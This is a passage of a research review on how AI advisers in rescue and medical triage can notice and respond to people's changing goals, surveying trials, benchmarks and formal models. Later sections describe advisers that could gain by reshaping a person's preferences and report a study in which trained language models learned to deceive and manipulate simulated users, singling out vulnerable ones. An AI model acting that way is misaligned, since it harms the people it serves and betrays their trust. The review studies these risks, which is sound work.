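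In three of four kinds of simulated grid with 64 squares, this method required 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when asking about every bottleneck. In the fourth kind, which had few bottlenecks, it didn't reduce the number of questions. On smaller grids, the average reduction was mostly between 13% and 41%.

The researchers also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single targeted question, and then a video of each robot doing the task. In the tour guide version, the thorough robot asked 22 questions, and 71% of people said they would buy the other one. In a coffee-making version, the thorough robot asked five questions and the share was 65%, which was not statistically significant on its own. Overall, 68.5% preferred the robot that asked one question, but nearly a third chose the thorough one.

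The study measured what people preferred, which reflects only part of the harm an interruption can do. The participants were watching a robot, so the questions didn't interrupt any work of their own. A question that makes a medic lose her place while dressing a wound could do much more harm than irritating her.

Two features make the method hard to use in an emergency. On the 64-square grids, working out which stages could be combined took more than five minutes on a large server, half the length of the Minecraft mission. The method also gives so much weight to avoiding questions that it will include an unnecessary stage rather than ask about it. A tourist may not mind an unnecessary river crossing, but a rescuer would lose less time answering a question than making a detour.

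Tulli and colleagues also assume that the unstated goals stay the same, but the principle also applies when goals change. Suppose the planner evacuating the hospital might now care more about keeping families together. If the current plan already keeps them together, the adviser has no reason to ask. It should ask when the next version of the plan would split a family to save ten minutes.

### When people step in

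People also give an adviser unprompted information when they override it. A robot can learn from where a person pushes it, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested whether it can also learn from the timing of the push.

The researchers used recordings of 120 people who each supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into coloured holes. The robot sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong colour, and people could take hold of it and correct it at any point, which gave 3,585 corrected movements. The researchers trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the robot's path and where the block was meant to go. They then ran the model in reverse, as in inverse planning, to estimate how likely the person would have been to step in at that moment for each possible target.

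The timing of a correction improved the robot's estimate of the person's target when the robot otherwise knew only where she had taken hold of its arm and which way she first pushed. Combining all three gave a better estimate than timing or position alone, as long as the correction came before the last tenth of the movement. When the researchers included corrections from the last tenth, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position alone. People who stepped in that late usually took hold of the arm near the target, so position was already enough to identify it. For the same reason, timing didn't improve the estimate once the person had finished the correction and let go.

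The model that predicted when people would step in used seven features of the robot's movement, such as whether the robot was heading straight for the target and how consistent its direction was. It did better than a model based only on the path's efficiency, which is the usual assumption behind the softmax rule. People seem to react to how a movement unfolds as well as to how efficient it is.

For an adviser, the equivalent is the moment when someone departs from its advice. A rescuer who rejects a route at once probably never wanted to go there. If she follows it for 20 seconds and then turns off, something may have changed on the way, such as her goal or what she knows about the building. That would be a good time to ask, since she has already stopped what she was doing. This extrapolates from the robot study, where the targets were fixed and people were correcting the robot's mistakes.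 Wang and colleagues also analysed the recordings afterwards, so they haven't yet shown that a robot can use timing to help someone as she works.

### Following up on long tasks

Some tasks last for days, and for most of that time the assistant has nothing useful to offer. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that wait until they have something to offer. For example, if someone describes the house she wants and nothing suitable is for sale, the assistant sets itself a reminder with the conditions for contacting her, checks new listings as they appear, and contacts her only if one fits.

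The ChronosBench benchmark covers buying a car, finding a house and booking tickets. In half of the test cases, nothing suitable ever turns up and the assistant should stay silent. In the harder cases, the user changes her requirements after the assistant first gets back to her, so the assistant has to replace the old reminder with a new one and wait again.

Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, completed 98% of the simple cases but only 72% of the harder ones. A version of the open model Qwen3-32B that the researchers had trained on similar conversations completed 85% of the harder ones. There were only 54 harder cases, so the difference between the two models is seven cases.

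The users in ChronosBench state their new requirements as soon as the assistant contacts them, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an assistant would notice a change that a user hadn't mentioned. It does suggest that a good time to check for one is when the assistant already has news to deliver. Suppose the planner asked in the morning for a bed in a burns unit, and one becomes free in the afternoon. The adviser has to interrupt her with the news anyway, so asking in the same message whether she still needs the bed takes little extra time. She can also correct a wrong assumption before anyone sends an ambulance.

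### Showing the inferred goal

An adviser can also display the goal it has inferred, so that the person has to respond only to correct a mistake. In the first example, suppose that glancing at the display reduces the value of the advice to the medic by 0.5, and correcting it reduces the value by a further 2. The adviser is wrong 30% of the time, so its advice is worth 10 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 8.9 on average, compared with 8 for asking every time.

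This depends on her noticing mistakes. If she catches only half of them, the average falls to 7.7, and asking directly is better again. Someone busy with a patient could easily miss a line of text on a screen, and the adviser might then take her silence as agreement.

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested an AI teammate that showed people the goals it had inferred for them. People felt they were collaborating better, but they didn't perform better. A goal display was more successful in the OnGoal chat program, but users there had time to read it. A display may therefore suit a planner at a desk better than a medic with little time to read. Even for the planner, satisfaction with the display is weak evidence that it has corrected any outdated goals.

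## What happens when advice serves an outdated goal

Suppose a rescuer has changed her goal and her AI adviser hasn't noticed. She may reject its next recommendation and lose whatever help the adviser could have given. She may follow the recommendation and work toward a goal she has dropped. Or she may check it first, which protects her from bad advice but takes time even when the advice is good.

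### Reject, follow or check

Whether it is best to follow advice, ignore it or check it first depends on how likely it is to be out of date. In the rescue mission, the rescuer lost 30 points by following outdated advice in minute 6. Suppose she loses 10 points by ignoring good advice, because she treats one fewer ordinary victim. Checking a recommendation takes five seconds, which loses her 2.9 points. If *q* is the chance that the advice is out of date, her average losses are as follows:

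| What she does | Average loss | Cheapest option when *q* is |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice | 30*q* | below 10% |
| Checks it first | 2.9 | between 10% and 71% |
| Rejects it | 10(1 − *q*) | above 71% |

If a check takes more than about 13 seconds, it is never worth the time. She should then follow the advice if *q* is below 25% and reject it otherwise.

She has to act on her own estimate of *q*, which may be badly wrong. If the adviser has been right for five minutes, she has good reason to think *q* is low, so she will probably follow its first few bad recommendations unless they are obviously wrong. She may then overcorrect and keep rejecting advice after the adviser has adapted to her new goal, so a single silent shift could cause losses from both mistakes.

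### Refusing a collaborator with other goals

People seem to reject advice firmly when they can easily see that it serves a different goal. Lee (2024), in *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, asked 132 people to imagine they were doctors at a clinic that could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient was worth 1 to 5 points in each of three categories: profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of condition. Participants had to collect as many points as possible while keeping relationship points at least 10 above profit points. Each point short of that target reduced the score by 10%, so a selection worth 150 points with a gap of 9 counted as 135.

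After making a selection, each participant saw the point totals of one by a fictitious human or automated collaborator, and could accept it or keep their own. Half of the collaborators offered the best selection that met the target. The others offered just as many points but missed the target because they favoured the wrong kind of points.

| Collaborator | Participants who accepted its selection | Participants who ended with the best selection |
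|---|---|---|
| Human, matching goals | 24 | 26 |
| Automated, matching goals | 15 | 18 |
| Human, mismatched goals | 0 | 6 |
| Automated, mismatched goals | 0 | 2 |

None of the 66 people with a mismatched collaborator accepted its selection, while 39 of the 66 with a matching one did. Refusing was sensible given the penalty, but it left people to rely on their own work. Eight people with a mismatched collaborator ended with the best selection, compared with 44 with a matching one. Only 10 of those 44 had found it by themselves, so most of the difference came from the collaborator's help.

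Lee reports no significant difference between the human and automated collaborators, but the test compared only the 24 people who accepted the human's selection with the 15 who accepted the automated one, leaving out those who declined. If the groups were equal in size, the acceptance rates were 73% and 45%, which is probably a real difference. The difference may have little to do with the quality of the advice, since some participants said they had accepted the human's selection to spare their collaborator's feelings or help their career.

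Lee's participants refused all mismatched advice, but people would probably be worse at detecting a mismatch elsewhere. The participants had unlimited time and could tell with a single subtraction that the selection missed the target. A rescuer can't tell so easily which goal an adviser's recommendation of a room serves.

Another of Lee's results is closer to a silent shift. Despite the instructions, 42 participants adopted their own goals, and 38 of them prioritized the severity of patients' conditions. Several said this was simply what one should do in healthcare. Apparently all 38 kept their own selections, which scored about 7 points below the best possible score of 153. Even the "matching" collaborator had the wrong goal for them, and Lee learned this only by interviewing them afterwards. Lee concludes that collaborators need a way to communicate goals during the task.

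### Systems matched to a medic's priorities

DARPA's *In the Moment* programme investigates whether people are more willing to hand high-stakes decisions to an AI system matched to them personally. It focuses on decisions where experts disagree, so nobody can judge the system by whether it gets the right answer. The researchers describe people by "attributes", roughly what we have been calling priorities. Examples include how much weight a medic gives her own safety and how strongly she prefers searching for more casualties to staying with the ones she has.

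Early results were mixed. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimated people's attributes from their triage choices, then asked them to rate decision-makers without revealing that these were AI systems. In a study of 32 participants, including military medics, nurses and emergency physicians, they measured how much people cared about the number of lives saved and about survivors' quality of life. A closer match between participant and decision-maker did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. One problem was that the researchers asked roughly 12 questions per attribute but estimated that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50.

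For the next study, the researchers simplified the scenarios and added a severity score for each casualty. A match on the number of lives saved now predicted trust and willingness to delegate, but a match on quality of life did not clearly predict them. When the researchers recalculated the results with a new scoring method, a match on either one predicted both outcomes. All these changes may have improved the measurement, but the researchers chose the new scoring method after seeing the data, so that result needs to be tested on new data.

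McVay, de Visser and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a study of 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, for the same programme. They assessed each person's priorities, then showed them decisions by a system that closely matched those priorities, one that matched them badly and an ordinary one. People tended to trust a system more when it matched them more closely, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. But when they had to choose between the matched system and the ordinary one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

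A possible explanation is that people find it hard to notice a mismatch in one system's decisions, but much easier when they can compare two. A rescuer with an outdated adviser usually has no second system to compare it with. The 85% comes from a forced choice between systems, so it doesn't measure how many people would have preferred to decide for themselves, an option Lee's participants had.

Civilians showed a similar pattern in a pilot study reported in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025). The 263 participants, who had no medical training, made triage choices and then rated their trust in artificial decision-makers that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by a factor of 1.87. The correlation between agreement and trust was again small, at 0.15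 for the 218 people recruited through Reddit and 0.22 for the 45 recruited through Amazon's online labour market.

The pilot also tested whether explanations make people more trusting. One group saw explanations by default, another had to press a button for them, and a third got none. In the pilot's estimates, going without an explanation lowered trust slightly more after a disagreement than after an agreement, although Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision. None of these differences was statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether an explanation can increase trust in advice that someone disagrees with.

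An assistant that understands a person's current goals also has to use them in its advice. In Bhat and colleagues' search missions, the benefit of learning students' priorities came from acting on them.

### Following advice under pressure

In all these experiments, people could take their time looking at the decisions. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), seven health professionals worked under time pressure. Each had to send simulated pandemic patients home, to a ward or to intensive care. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited.

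In one version of the task, an AI agent recommended care for each patient. The professionals took a recommendation as confirmation when it matched their own view, and many changed their decision when it didn't. They assumed that its recommendations reflected what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best."

The agent's recommendations came from ten non-experts, not from other doctors. The researchers had asked them what care each patient should get if resources were unlimited, and the agent recommended the most popular answer that still had a bed free. Its advice therefore largely reflected the priorities of conventional care, although the professionals were working in a crisis. They could hardly have known this from the recommendations, and most felt they had no time to read the explanations.

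Seven interviews can't show how often people follow advice that serves the wrong goal, and the researchers didn't report whether the changed decisions were worse. But the contrast with Lee's study fits the calculation above. Lee's participants could check the advice in seconds and had no deadline, so they caught every mismatch. Checking would have taken the interviewed professionals more time than their patients had.

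Explanations could even make outdated advice harder to catch. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) point out that explanations tailored to a person's own criteria can steer that person's decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. Suppose a rescuer has begun to put her safety first, but her AI adviser still recommends the route it chose for speed. She may find the advice more convincing if the adviser wrongly calls the route safe than if it truthfully calls it the fastest.

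Following advice that serves an outdated goal can still make sense. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that it can be rational to delegate a particular decision to an adviser whose values differ considerably from one's own, if the adviser is more accurate or has better options available.

For example, suppose a rescuer used to put critical victims first but now just wants to treat as many people as possible. Each room takes 30 seconds to reach. On her own, she finds an ordinary victim in half the rooms she tries. Her adviser still directs her to critical victims, and 80% of the rooms it recommends have one. Critical victims take twice as long to treat, yet she would treat about 1.1 people a minute with the outdated advice and 0.9 without it. After minute 5 the critical victims are dead, and the same advice is worthless. The value of outdated advice depends on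 how much the old goal still has in common with the new one.

### The cost of checking everything

In a second version of the triage task, the agent divided the patients between itself and the professional. It based this on the professional's answers to a questionnaire about which patients to favour, and the professional could overrule the division at any time.

Most of the professionals found it hard to keep track of the whole situation. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because each intensive-care bed the agent filled was one they could no longer use. Three said this put them under too much pressure. Two others didn't feel this pressure, because they had noticed that the agent's decisions followed the values they had given it. They left the agent to work and spent the time on their own patients.

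In the third version, the agent made all the decisions while the professional watched and could ask for explanations. One participant described the problem: "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients."

An adviser that falls behind a change of goal could therefore waste time even when it does no direct harm. The two professionals who stopped checking did so because they trusted the agent to share their values. If they had later seen it favour patients they no longer wanted to favour, they would probably have gone back to watching everything. Time pressure made some professionals accept advice without checking it, while others kept checking until they lost track of the overall situation, perhaps because they still felt responsible for every patient.

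### AI advisers in the rescue trials

The Minecraft rescue trials are the largest test of AI advisers in a task where working goals naturally change. In one of the later studies, 111 three-person teams each ran two 17-minute missions with one of six AI advisers, a human adviser or no adviser. It is still unclear whether the AI advisers improved the teams' scores.

*TRIBE* sorted the missions into eight groups by how the teams talked, then ranked the groups by average score. Of the 28 missions without an adviser, 16 were in the three highest-scoring groups. With an AI adviser, 9 to 15 out of 28 missions were in those groups, depending on the adviser.

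The researchers argue that this happened because stronger teams ended up without an adviser by chance. In support of this, those teams seemed to communicate better from the start. But the only measure of a team's strength here is how it talked during the missions, and the same analysis found that every AI adviser changed how teams talked. The analysis therefore can't separate the effect of having better teams from the effect of leaving teams alone. It gives no reason to think that the AI advisers raised scores overall.

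After advice from the University of Southern California's system, teams were 12.5 percentage points more likely to move to a better group than to a worse one, compared with 5.5 points after advice from the human adviser. After advice from each of the other five AI advisers, teams were slightly more likely to move to a worse group than to a better one. Good teams were most likely to stay as they were after advice from Carnegie Mellon's system, and the researchers suggest that successful teams may have dismissed its advice.

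Most teams changed how they talked between 10% and 20% of the way through a mission, as the two minutes of planning ended and the search began. An adviser that had based its view of a team on the planning talk would have had to revise that view within the first few minutes. However, the researchers studied patterns of conversation and didn't measure whether the teams' goals had changed or whether any advice was out of date.

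### A mismatch from the start

None of these experiments changes a person's goal partway through and then measures how she responds to an adviser that has or hasn't adjusted to the change. Lee gave each collaborator fixed goals. The In the Moment researchers match a system to a profile they measured beforehand, and van der Waa and colleagues' agent relied on a questionnaire from before the task. These studies therefore measure the benefit of an adviser agreeing with someone, but not the benefit of it noticing that she has changed. The benchmarks in which goals do change midway use simulated users.

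People probably make different mistakes when an adviser is mismatched from the start than when their own goal changes partway through. Someone whose goal has just changed may have been getting good advice for an hour, which gives them a reason to trust the adviser that someone meeting a mismatched adviser for the first time doesn't have. Experiments that start with a mismatch are therefore likely to underestimate how often people follow outdated advice.

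The triage agent's scoring rule shows how the agent could miss a small change in a doctor's preferences. A patient with average symptoms starts at 2 points and needs 2.5 for intensive care. Suppose a doctor says before her shift that she favours patients under 60 and patients with children. Each preference a patient matches adds 0.25 points, so a 45-year-old parent with average symptoms reaches 2.5 and gets an intensive-care bed. If the doctor stops favouring parents halfway through the shift, the same patient should score 2.25 and go to the ward. The agent would still assign the intensive-care bed, possibly the last one, and cite her earlier answers as the reason.

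Cohn and colleagues deliberately treat attributes as stable. They describe a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible. She begins with the patients most likely to survive, and turns to more critical ones once she has saved enough of the others. Her attribute stays the same throughout, and they warn against misreading this kind of adaptation as inconsistency. They are right about such cases, where only the working goal changes. But a system that assumes constant priorities can't recognise a medic whose priorities have really changed, for instance one who starts to put her own safety first after a second explosion.

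This assumption becomes riskier as people give up more control. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase of In the Moment, which began in April 2025, aims for AI that makes high-stakes decisions without human oversight. Nobody would then be able to check or reject a decision that served an outdated priority.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could change what participants earn points for halfway through a task and give them an adviser that adapts immediately, after several actions, or never. They could measure how many outdated recommendations people follow and how long they keep refusing good advice after the adviser has caught up.

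### An adviser that knows but barely moves

An adviser can also learn that a person's goal has changed and still give much the same advice. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the range of recommendations a commercial language model can produce once its vendor has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. An organisation using the model can change its instructions but not its training, so the model may be unable to give some recommendations however the organisation words its request.

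Park gave models 20 decisions with two options each and tested whether they would reverse their recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. The models were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after the vendor's training. Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation after that training, and GPT and Claude were about as rigid as the trained Llama, or more so. In a separate task, the models ranked the groups that a decision would affect. The vendor's training changed which groups Llama favoured, so an organisation may adopt its vendor's priorities without choosing them.

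Park also calculates how much flexibility a reversal requires. Suppose a model gives its usual recommendation with probability *p*₀ under neutral instructions. The distance its behaviour has to move before the other option becomes as likely is at least

$$\kappa = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\bigl(4p_0(1-p_0)\bigr)$$

This uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The last column of the table shows how far a model could move if its training allowed a divergence of 0.51, which is just enough to bring the first model to even odds.

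| Usual recommendation under neutral instructions | Distance needed to reach even odds | Usual recommendation after moving 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.51 | 50% |
| 99% of the time | 1.61 | 77% |
| 99.9% of the time | 2.76 | 87% |

The third model would still give its old recommendation seven times out of eight under the instructions that make the first model undecided. A planner who told such an adviser about her new priority might reasonably conclude that it hadn't understood her.

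The formula doesn't measure how much a real model can change its recommendations, which depends on its training and on the subject. The decisions Park studied were management dilemmas that often tested a vendor's values directly, such as honesty against a business advantage. A vendor has good reason to make a model's recommendations hard to change in those cases, because the same rigidity prevents harmful recommendations. It may be easier for a model to switch from one defensible order of treatment to another.

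Tests on triage suggest that models adjust their decisions when told to serve a different goal, but only partly. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) told four open models which attribute to prioritize. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are worse, and without instructions the model treats the thief first. When told to give weight to moral merit, it treats the other person first.

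The researchers asked each model to show both a high and a low level of every attribute, so a model that gives the same answer whatever it is told will be right half the time. Without instructions, the models scored about 50%. With instructions, they scored between 66% and 75% on average. If each scenario has two options, a score of 75% means the instruction changed the recommendation as intended in only about half of the scenarios, and a score of 66% means it did so in about a third. On attitudes to risk, the smaller of the two Llama models stayed at exactly 50%, so telling it the person's priority made no overall difference.

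One remedy is to look at how the instruction changes the model's answers instead of taking the most common answer. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question five times with the person's priority and five times with its opposite, then subtract each option's second count from its first. Suppose the model recommends option A four times and option B once when told to be fair, but A all five times when told to be unfair. A wins a majority of the "fair" answers, but its net score is −1 and B's is +1, so the method chooses B.

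On 62 triage scenarios, the method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 73% to 81% when the target was a high level of an attribute and from 64% to 85% when it was a low level. Llama 2 13B improved less, and Falcon 7B hardly improved at all. These are small, old models, but the method needs no retraining, so an adviser could use it with a newer one. However, the method requires ten answers for every recommendation, and in the example above B wins because of a single answer, which could easily be chance.

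## Which changes to follow, and when the adviser caused them

An adviser that tracked a person's goals perfectly would still have to decide which changes to act on. People revise their priorities because they have reconsidered or learned something, but they also choose differently when tired, frightened or not paying attention. Sometimes the adviser has changed what they want.

Following the latest judgement is often right. *Changes of triage by GPs during the course of prehospital emergency situations* covers 240 emergency patients in a Norwegian island community. After examining them, doctors lowered the priority set at the first call in 42% of cases and raised it in 11%. In about a quarter of the cases they raised, the patient had got worse since the call. An adviser that kept the first priority would have been wrong about roughly half of the patients in the study.

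Now suppose a doctor has been on duty for 14 hours. All night she has given intensive-care beds to the patients most likely to survive. For the last bed, she picks the first name on the list without opening the file of the second patient, whose chances are much better. If the adviser concludes that she has stopped caring about survival and ranks the next ten patients accordingly, it will repeat her lapse in those rankings. It should show her the unopened file instead.

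The latest judgement deserves more weight when it rests on better information. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, a Danish study, describes a patient with headache and chest pain whose triage rating went from green to orange to yellow within 30 minutes. A nurse raised the urgency because a protocol for those symptoms required it, and a physician lowered it after a thorough examination. If the nurse had applied the protocol after the examination, the latest rating would have been the less informed one.

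The time of day is a poor guide to which judgements to discount. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* reports that nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 08:00 and 21.1% around midnight. People probably call about different problems at night, so the increase may not reflect fatigue. Workload may matter more. In *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors*, nurses made more triage errors on the busy evening shift than on the quieter night shift.

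### Moral judgements that change within days

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how steady people's priorities are when nothing obvious has happened to change them. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

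People made 60 such choices in each session and attended up to five sessions within about two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The pairs ranged from the easiest, where one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, to the hardest, where four favoured each. The researchers analysed only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, so less attentive people may be less consistent than these results suggest.

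Participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were less consistent if they found the pair harder, if they weighed more features and, to a lesser extent, if they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes are more than random noise. But the link with difficulty is weak evidence for that, because someone who follows the softmax rule and never changes her priorities will also waver most when two options are nearly equal.

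The researchers also fitted a separate model of each person's priorities to each session and checked how often the same person's models agreed on 10,000 new pairs. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Two models fitted to 60 choices each would differ somewhat even if the person hadn't changed, so the decline over time is better evidence of real change than the disagreement alone.

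Splitting people at the median on both measures gave four groups. The 147 people with steady answers and steady models relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, as did the 49 with steady answers but changing models. Another 55 had unsteady answers but steady models. The remaining 153 were unsteady on both measures, and the weight they gave each feature kept changing.

These differences affected how well an AI could predict people's choices. A model trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher, on average, for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Predictions for the least steady group also got worse with time. When a model was trained on one session and tested on later ones, errors clearly rose with the number of choices since training in three of four cases.

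It is less clear how the adviser should respond to this. The adviser should prefer people's earlier answers if they came to rely on fewer features because they were tired and took a shortcut, but their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them. People who kept weighing many features may not have settled their views yet, or may think that such a decision deserves a fresh look each time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons too. *HorizonBench* (2026) collected such data from 160 people, who completed seven surveys over 13 weeks and explained in writing why their everyday preferences had changed.

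The kidney results suggest how much weight to give one surprising choice. Suppose an adviser gives a 5% chance that a doctor's priorities have changed, and then she makes a choice that fits the new priorities and not the old. If she goes against her own priorities 6% of the time, the chance of a change rises to 45%, and a second such choice raises it to 93%. If she does so 20% of the time, the chance rises to only 17% after one such choice, 46% after two, and 77% after three.

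This assumes that lapses are independent, but lapses caused by fatigue or panic are not. An exhausted doctor's second odd choice is likely to have the same cause as her first, so it adds little evidence. Choices made after she has rested would be more informative, but a ten-minute rescue leaves no time for rest. The participants were also laypeople judging invented cases over days, so the figures may not apply to doctors in an emergency.

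### One outcome, several judges

Even when the adviser knows that a change is real, it has to decide which of the person's judgements to follow, because the person may rate the same advice differently before and after the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced *dynamic-reward Markov decision processes* to describe this problem.

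An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's *cognitive state* θ, which covers anything that affects how she rates an outcome, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The adviser's action *a* can change both the state of the world *s* and the person:

$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can also rate what happens while the person is in a different state. For example, a medic can judge at noon how she would want an adviser to treat her at midnight. If no plan is best according to every reward function she might come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*. The adviser's designers then have to choose which goals count. Three natural choices are

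$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

One of these sums uses the person's initial goal to evaluate every step, another uses the goal the person has at each step, and the third uses the final goal for every step.

Suppose a medic must decide twice whether to treat the worst injured patient or prepare patients for an ambulance. At first she rates treatment at 10 and preparation at 4. By the second decision her goal has shifted, for reasons unrelated to the adviser, and she rates treatment at 2 and preparation at 8.

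| Plan | Judged by the initial goal | Judged by the current goal at each step | Judged by the final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat, then treat | **20** | 12 | 4 |
| Treat, then prepare | 14 | **18** | 10 |
| Prepare, then treat | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| Prepare, then prepare | 8 | 12 | **16** |

The best plan depends on which of her goals we judge it by. An adviser that serves her initial goal recommends treatment throughout. One that serves her current goal switches from treatment to preparation when she does. One that serves her final goal recommends preparation from the start, before she wants it.

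A compromise between the medic's two goals still requires choosing how much weight to give each. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh together the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. If the medic's two goals count equally, all four plans score 12, and giving either goal even slightly more weight decides what the adviser recommends.

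### Why changing the goal can pay

So far the medic's goal has shifted by itself. Now suppose the adviser can persuade her that bandaging minor wounds is enough, instead of making the first recommendation. Under her initial goal, she rates the persuasion at −5 and the bandaging at 1. Once persuaded, she rates them at 10 and 30.

This plan scores −4 by her initial goal, far below the 20 she could have had. It scores −5 + 30 = 25 by her current goal at each step, which beats the previous best of 18, and 40 by her final goal, compared with 16. An adviser trained to maximise either of the last two totals would learn to persuade her, because a person who wants something easy is easier to satisfy. It could learn this without intending to manipulate her.

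Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he rates seeing more of them at 100. If each step is scored by the goal Bob holds at that step, turning him into a conspiracy theorist scores lower than leaving him alone over two steps (0 against 20) but higher over three (100 against 30). If his final goal is used instead, it scores higher after a single step. They also prove that, in a simple class of problems with one irreversible change, scoring by current goals always favors influence if the system plans far enough ahead and the changed person would be more satisfied on average.

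An assistant whose only job is to help can face the same incentive. In a cooking game from the same research, a player enjoys delivering finished soups but would come to enjoy adding onions if she did it more often. Each soup needs three onions, so she would then get more enjoyment from each soup. A robot that maximises her satisfaction at each moment could therefore gain by blocking the plates until she gives up and fetches onions. If the robot served her initial goal instead, it could gain by keeping her away from the onions, in case she came to like adding them.

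Planning only one step ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. A recommender that plans only for the next click will choose clickbait, because it doesn't account for the reader later losing trust in its suggestions.

### Eight objectives, each with a flaw

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including two that try to rule out harmful influence directly.

| What the adviser maximises, and by whose judgement | Main weakness |
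|---|---|
| Reward by the current goal at each step | Making the person easier to satisfy can pay |
| Reward by the final goal | The same, more strongly, since earlier objections don't count |
| Reward by the initial goal | Can lock the person into that goal, or make her unhappy in pursuing it |
| Reward by the goals she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on those goals, and can still influence her |
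| Reward by the current goal, using only advice that leaves her goals to develop as they would have anyway | Often allows only inaction |
| Reward at the next step only | Misses later harm and makes the adviser less capable |
| Reward by one goal that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her |
| Advice that every goal she might have rates at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

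Following only a person's initial goal can serve that person badly, even though an assistant that ignores later goals seems to have no reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but a poet's life would make him miserable. An assistant serving that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

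The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call *ParetoUD*, is the safest. If several kinds of advice pass its test, the adviser chooses one that no other passing option beats on one goal without doing worse on another. But Bob's two reward functions conflict so completely that leaving him alone is the only option that passes.

Their examples are tiny and they chose the numbers themselves, so the comparison shows that each objective can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the system knows all the person's possible goals and how those goals change. They point out that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge.

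One pair of examples suggests that no formula of this kind could be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudge at −100 now, but at 100 once she has energy. Her problem has the same numbers and structure as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging her and object to converting him. The difference lies outside the model, for example in whether the person would accept the change after thinking it over with accurate information.

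The model also represents both a considered revision and exhaustion as changes in θ, so it doesn't distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues deliberately leave open whether tiredness or a false belief should count as a change in reward. To apply any of these objectives sensibly, an adviser therefore first needs the kind of evidence about people's reasons that Keswani and colleagues call for.

### Evidence and replies since then

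Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users to test whether such incentives affect real training. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive those users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others properly. The users were simulated and the researchers designed the settings to study this problem, so the results show that training can produce this behavior but not how common it is in commercial systems.

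In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful. In their view, influence on people's preferences is natural and unavoidable, so designers should limit it rather than try to eliminate it. They let the system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, as long as it doesn't set her immediate wants against her deeper values or make her factual beliefs less accurate, and she can endorse the result afterwards. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

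Their most concrete constraint is an *influence budget*. It compares the person's expected preferences θ under the adviser's policy π with her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

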